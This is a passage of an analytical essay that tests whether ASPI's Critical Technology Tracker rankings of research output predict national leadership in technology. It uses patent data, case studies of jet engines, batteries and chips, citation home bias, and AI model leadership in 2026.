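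The Tracker counts the top 10% of papers, a much wider group than any of these. The percentage falls as the group widens, so it is probably below 40% for the papers that decide the rankings. A bigger problem is that these figures don't show who owns the patents. Anyone can read a published paper, and an American company can patent a device that builds on Chinese research. A forecast of which country will lead in a technology needs evidence that the benefits of research mostly stay in the country where the authors work.

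Patent data for each country would help, but the 2023 report left it out because ownership is hard to trace. In 2024 Wong Leung and colleagues analysed patents for two technologies, using data from IP Australia. They counted only patent families (sets of applications for the same invention) that were still valid or under review.

In aircraft engines, China's yearly output of highly cited papers passed America's in 2011. The United States still filed the most patent families each year until 2019 and had the largest accumulated stock until 2021. China led on both by 2022. This delay of roughly a decade fits Gaida's horizon well. In chip design and fabrication, China had also overtaken the United States in yearly papers and patent activity, but Taiwan ranked seventh for recent research and third for accumulated patents.

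Patent counts can mislead too, because many patents matter very little. ASPI found this before it built the Tracker, in a pilot project on biotechnology and energy. The Strategist's *Benchmarking critical technologies in an era of strategic competition* (2021) reported that Chinese applicants filed a disproportionately large number of patents at home, and that these had little competitive impact. Australia and India filed far fewer patents than the United States, but theirs had a similar impact. Chinese companies seemed to be patenting specific applications to win a market first and improve the product later, so the article didn't conclude that China's approach was failing.

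More recent totals show how differently papers and patents can rank countries. Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) gives figures from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. The last column comes from the Tracker's 2026 edition, as reported by The Strategist:

| Country | Patent applications in 2025 | Technologies in which it ranked in the top five for research (of 74) |
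|---|---|---|
| Japan | 466,301 | 3 |
| South Korea | 319,210 | 36 |
| Germany | 132,714 | 27 |
| India | 105,163 | 56 |

China ranked first in both research and patent applications, with 1.9 million applications to the United States' 489,766. Below the top two, the research and patent rankings are almost opposite. Japan applied for nearly as many patents as the United States but hardly appears in the research rankings, while India does very well in research but applied for less than a quarter as many patents as Japan. An exact match is unlikely because the patent totals cover every kind of invention, but differences this large suggest that a country's research rank is a poor guide to how much its companies invent.

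A comparison for each technology would be more informative, but the 2026 edition ranks countries only by papers. ASPI says it is working towards adding patents. In June 2026 it thanked IP Australia for help with patent searches and analysis, and noted that this help was not an endorsement of the Tracker's findings.

### Jet engines, batteries and chips

A patented invention still has to be turned into a product. Gaida and colleagues raised this problem themselves with jet engines, a field in which China had a large research lead but its engines were reportedly unreliable. Making extremely reliable engines takes different skills from researching them, and China depended entirely on American and Swedish companies for the precision steel in high-performance engine bearings. They thought China's research lead most likely reflected a government effort to solve these problems. Gaida told Lee that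 China already seemed to be making progress, and that domestically made engines were starting to appear in its fighter jets.

By 2024, China was producing about 70% of the high-impact research on aircraft engines and had all ten of the top institutions. Wong Leung and colleagues nevertheless used engines as their example of a field in which China led in research because it was behind in the technology. China's yearly output of this research had overtaken America's thirteen years earlier, and China had since taken the lead in patents but not in engines. Gaida had spoken only of where capability "might get to", which could mean that China would build better engines than before or that it would build the world's best. The forecast of better engines is modest and has probably come true. The report's alarm would be justified if China came to build the best, which had not happened within ten years.

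Batteries are the best example of research foretelling a technological lead. China's share of the research rose from the early 2000s, and by 2022 it made 77% of the world's electric batteries. Two Chinese companies, CATL and BYD, made half of those used in electric vehicles. But China's government had decided more than 20 years earlier to lead the world in electric vehicles, and it reportedly spent US$29 billion on subsidies and tax breaks between 2009 and 2022. The same plan may have produced both the papers and the factories. If so, the papers were still a good sign of what was coming, but a country that copied only the research spending shouldn't expect the same result. The United States and Japan pioneered lithium-ion batteries in the 1980s but later fell behind.

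China's research lead looked much the same in a field where it dominated production and in one where it was catching up. ASPI (2023) acknowledged in its June update that a lead could mean either. Readers can tell which only if they already know something about the country's manufacturing, in which case the Tracker adds less than it appears to.

Chips are a useful test because the American research lead is old enough to judge. In 2003 the United States published seven times as much high-impact research on chip design and fabrication as the Netherlands, which was second, and 35 times as much as China. Two decades later the United States was still strong in design, but its research lead had not secured the manufacturing. Taiwan made most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML made the essential machines.

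The same history partly supports Gaida. The Netherlands ranked second for research in 2003–2007 and Taiwan third, so both had strong research before they became indispensable. The Netherlands has since dropped to 20th and Taiwan to seventh. Their earlier ranks were a much better guide to their present importance than their current ranks are, as one would expect if research leads production by many years. The Tracker's early data identified the right group of countries, but did not show which of them would end up making the chips.

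### Citations from home

All of this assumes that citations mean the same thing in every country. Gaida and colleagues noted that researchers are more likely to cite papers from their own country, which raises the citation rates of countries that publish a lot.

Some citations from home result from a country's size. If Chinese researchers write 40% of the papers in a field and pay no attention to nationality, about 40% of the citations to any paper will come from China. Home bias means citing compatriots more than this. Even if every country had the same bias, it would help the largest countries most. Suppose a paper needs 30 citations to reach the top 10%, and a Chinese paper and a Dutch paper would each get 27 if researchers ignored nationality. Because there are so many more Chinese researchers, a slight preference for compatriots might add five citations to the Chinese paper and one to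 the Dutch paper, so only the Chinese paper would count.

The Tracker's rules do little to correct for researchers' tendency to favour work from their own country when citing. Leaving out citations from lesser journals removes some of this bias, but if a Chinese author favours Chinese work in an international journal, those citations still count in full. Neither fractional credit nor the H-index corrects for this. Ignoring all domestic citations would penalise large countries too heavily. If China wrote half the papers in a field, its papers would lose half their potential citations, while Dutch papers would lose hardly any.

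The 2023 shares do show how much bias it would take to change the leader. Suppose that correcting for it pushed some Chinese papers below the cut-off, and that other countries filled those places in proportion to their existing shares. China would lose first place if it lost this proportion of its highly cited papers:

| Technology | Proportion of China's highly cited papers |
|---|---|
| Electric batteries | 61% |
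| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | 53% |
| Machine learning | 36% |
| Protective cybersecurity | 23% |
| Quantum sensors | 1% |

Home bias is very unlikely to explain the lead in batteries, but it could easily explain the lead in quantum sensors. Whether it explains the lead in cybersecurity is uncertain. Correcting for home bias could also lower a technology's monopoly rating without changing which country leads.

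### Research outside the journals

The Tracker also misses classified work and unpublished company research. Wong Leung and colleagues suggested that secrecy might explain part of America's decline in sensitive fields. American output in mesh networks, where devices pass messages to each other without fixed infrastructure, peaked in 2008. Some later work may have moved into classified programs or company laboratories.

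This is plausible, but it's hard to test, and any country that had fallen behind could use it as an excuse. Wong Leung and colleagues thought that in many other cases the earlier leaders had underestimated the competition. Secrecy affects China's figures too, although some of its military research is public. For example, the top institution for aircraft engine research is the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army.

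The gap in company research is easier to see. In 2003–2007, Philips ranked third in the world for research on chips and Samsung fifth for radiofrequency communications. In 2019–2023, only two companies from outside the United States made the top 20 in any technology: Toshiba's British division, in quantum communications, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which came 20th in chip design and fabrication. Huawei was the best-placed Chinese company in radiofrequency communications, which includes 5G, but it ranked 58th, so the measure is plainly missing much of what companies know about making products.

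### What the later editions found

China's lead in published research has grown in every main edition:

| Edition | Years of papers | Technologies | Led by China | High monopoly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2018–2022 | 44 | 37 | 8 |
| August 2024 | 2019–2023 | 64 | 57 | 24 |
| December 2025 | 2020–2024 | 74 | 66 | 33 |
| March 2026 | 2021–2025 | 74 | 69 | 41 |

The 2024 edition added the most because its data went back to 2003. The United States led in 60 of the 64 technologies in 2003–2007 but only seven in 2019–2023, while China's total rose from three to 57. The number of technologies in which India ranked in the top five rose from four to 45. These changes were too large and too gradual to be the result of one unusual year of data.

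China led in eight of the ten technologies added in the December 2025 edition. The Strategist reported that four of these, including generative AI and computer vision, had a high monopoly risk. In the same edition's data, the United States employed the largest share of the researchers behind both the top 1% and the top 10% of papers. These figures cover only researchers with usable career records, so they don't contradict China's lead in papers, but they make the United States look stronger than the country rankings do.

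In the 2026 edition, which The Strategist published on 31 March, China overtook the United States in three fields where the US had held a narrow lead: natural language processing, genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy.

None of this confirms Gaida's forecast, because the later editions again measure research, and the forecast was about what research leads to. Four of the five years of data in the 2026 edition were also in the previous one, so a lead can hardly disappear between the two, and its persistence is weak evidence that it will last.

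ASPI's claims have nevertheless become stronger. In its December 2025 article, ASPI said that the Tracker measured research performance, not a country's overall strength. It repeated the point in its 2026 article but concluded that, in many critical fields, the question was no longer how to compete with China but how to avoid depending on it. That conclusion would follow if high monopoly ratings had usually been followed by real monopolies. ASPI intends the rating to be a leading indicator of military capability and market share, so the rating's record could be checked.

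Batteries and jet engines are only two cases, and they suggest different answers. The data going back to 2003 allows a fair check across more technologies. In 2013–2017, about ten years ago, China led the United States in 28 of the 64 technologies. Someone could count how many of those 28 China now leads in product quality or market share, then do the same for the technologies in which it was behind.

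### AI in late 2026

AI offers an early test of the 2023 rankings. China had nearly twice America's share of high-impact research on machine learning, while the United States was narrowly ahead in natural language processing. In late 2026 the strongest public models are American. The Lowy Institute's *US-China*, published on 17 November, cites the institute's finding that the United States clearly leads in the most advanced models because it has far more computing power. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

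Anyone who used the machine learning ranking to predict who would have the best models in 2026 would have been wrong. China's research still indicated real ability, because a country without strong researchers could not have produced the leading open-weight models. As with jet engines, the research lead came with rapid progress but not first place.

It is too early to count this as a failure of Gaida's forecast, because his five years don't end until March 2028. Chatbots are also only one use of machine learning, and the order may be different in others, such as robotics and medical imaging.

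The result is harder to interpret because computing power also matters. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the Lowy Institute describes a Chinese start-up that rented restricted chips from an Indonesian firm. If Chinese developers could buy as many chips as their American rivals, their models might be as good or better. In that case the Tracker would be an accurate guide to China's researchers but not to which country has the best technology. Gaida and his co-authors had expected controls on chipmaking to hold China back, so they did not think research alone would determine which country led in technology.

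Natural language processing will be a cleaner test. China took the research lead only in the 2026 edition, when American companies still had the best language models. On Gaida's five-to-ten-year horizon, the effects of that change should appear between 2031 and 2036.
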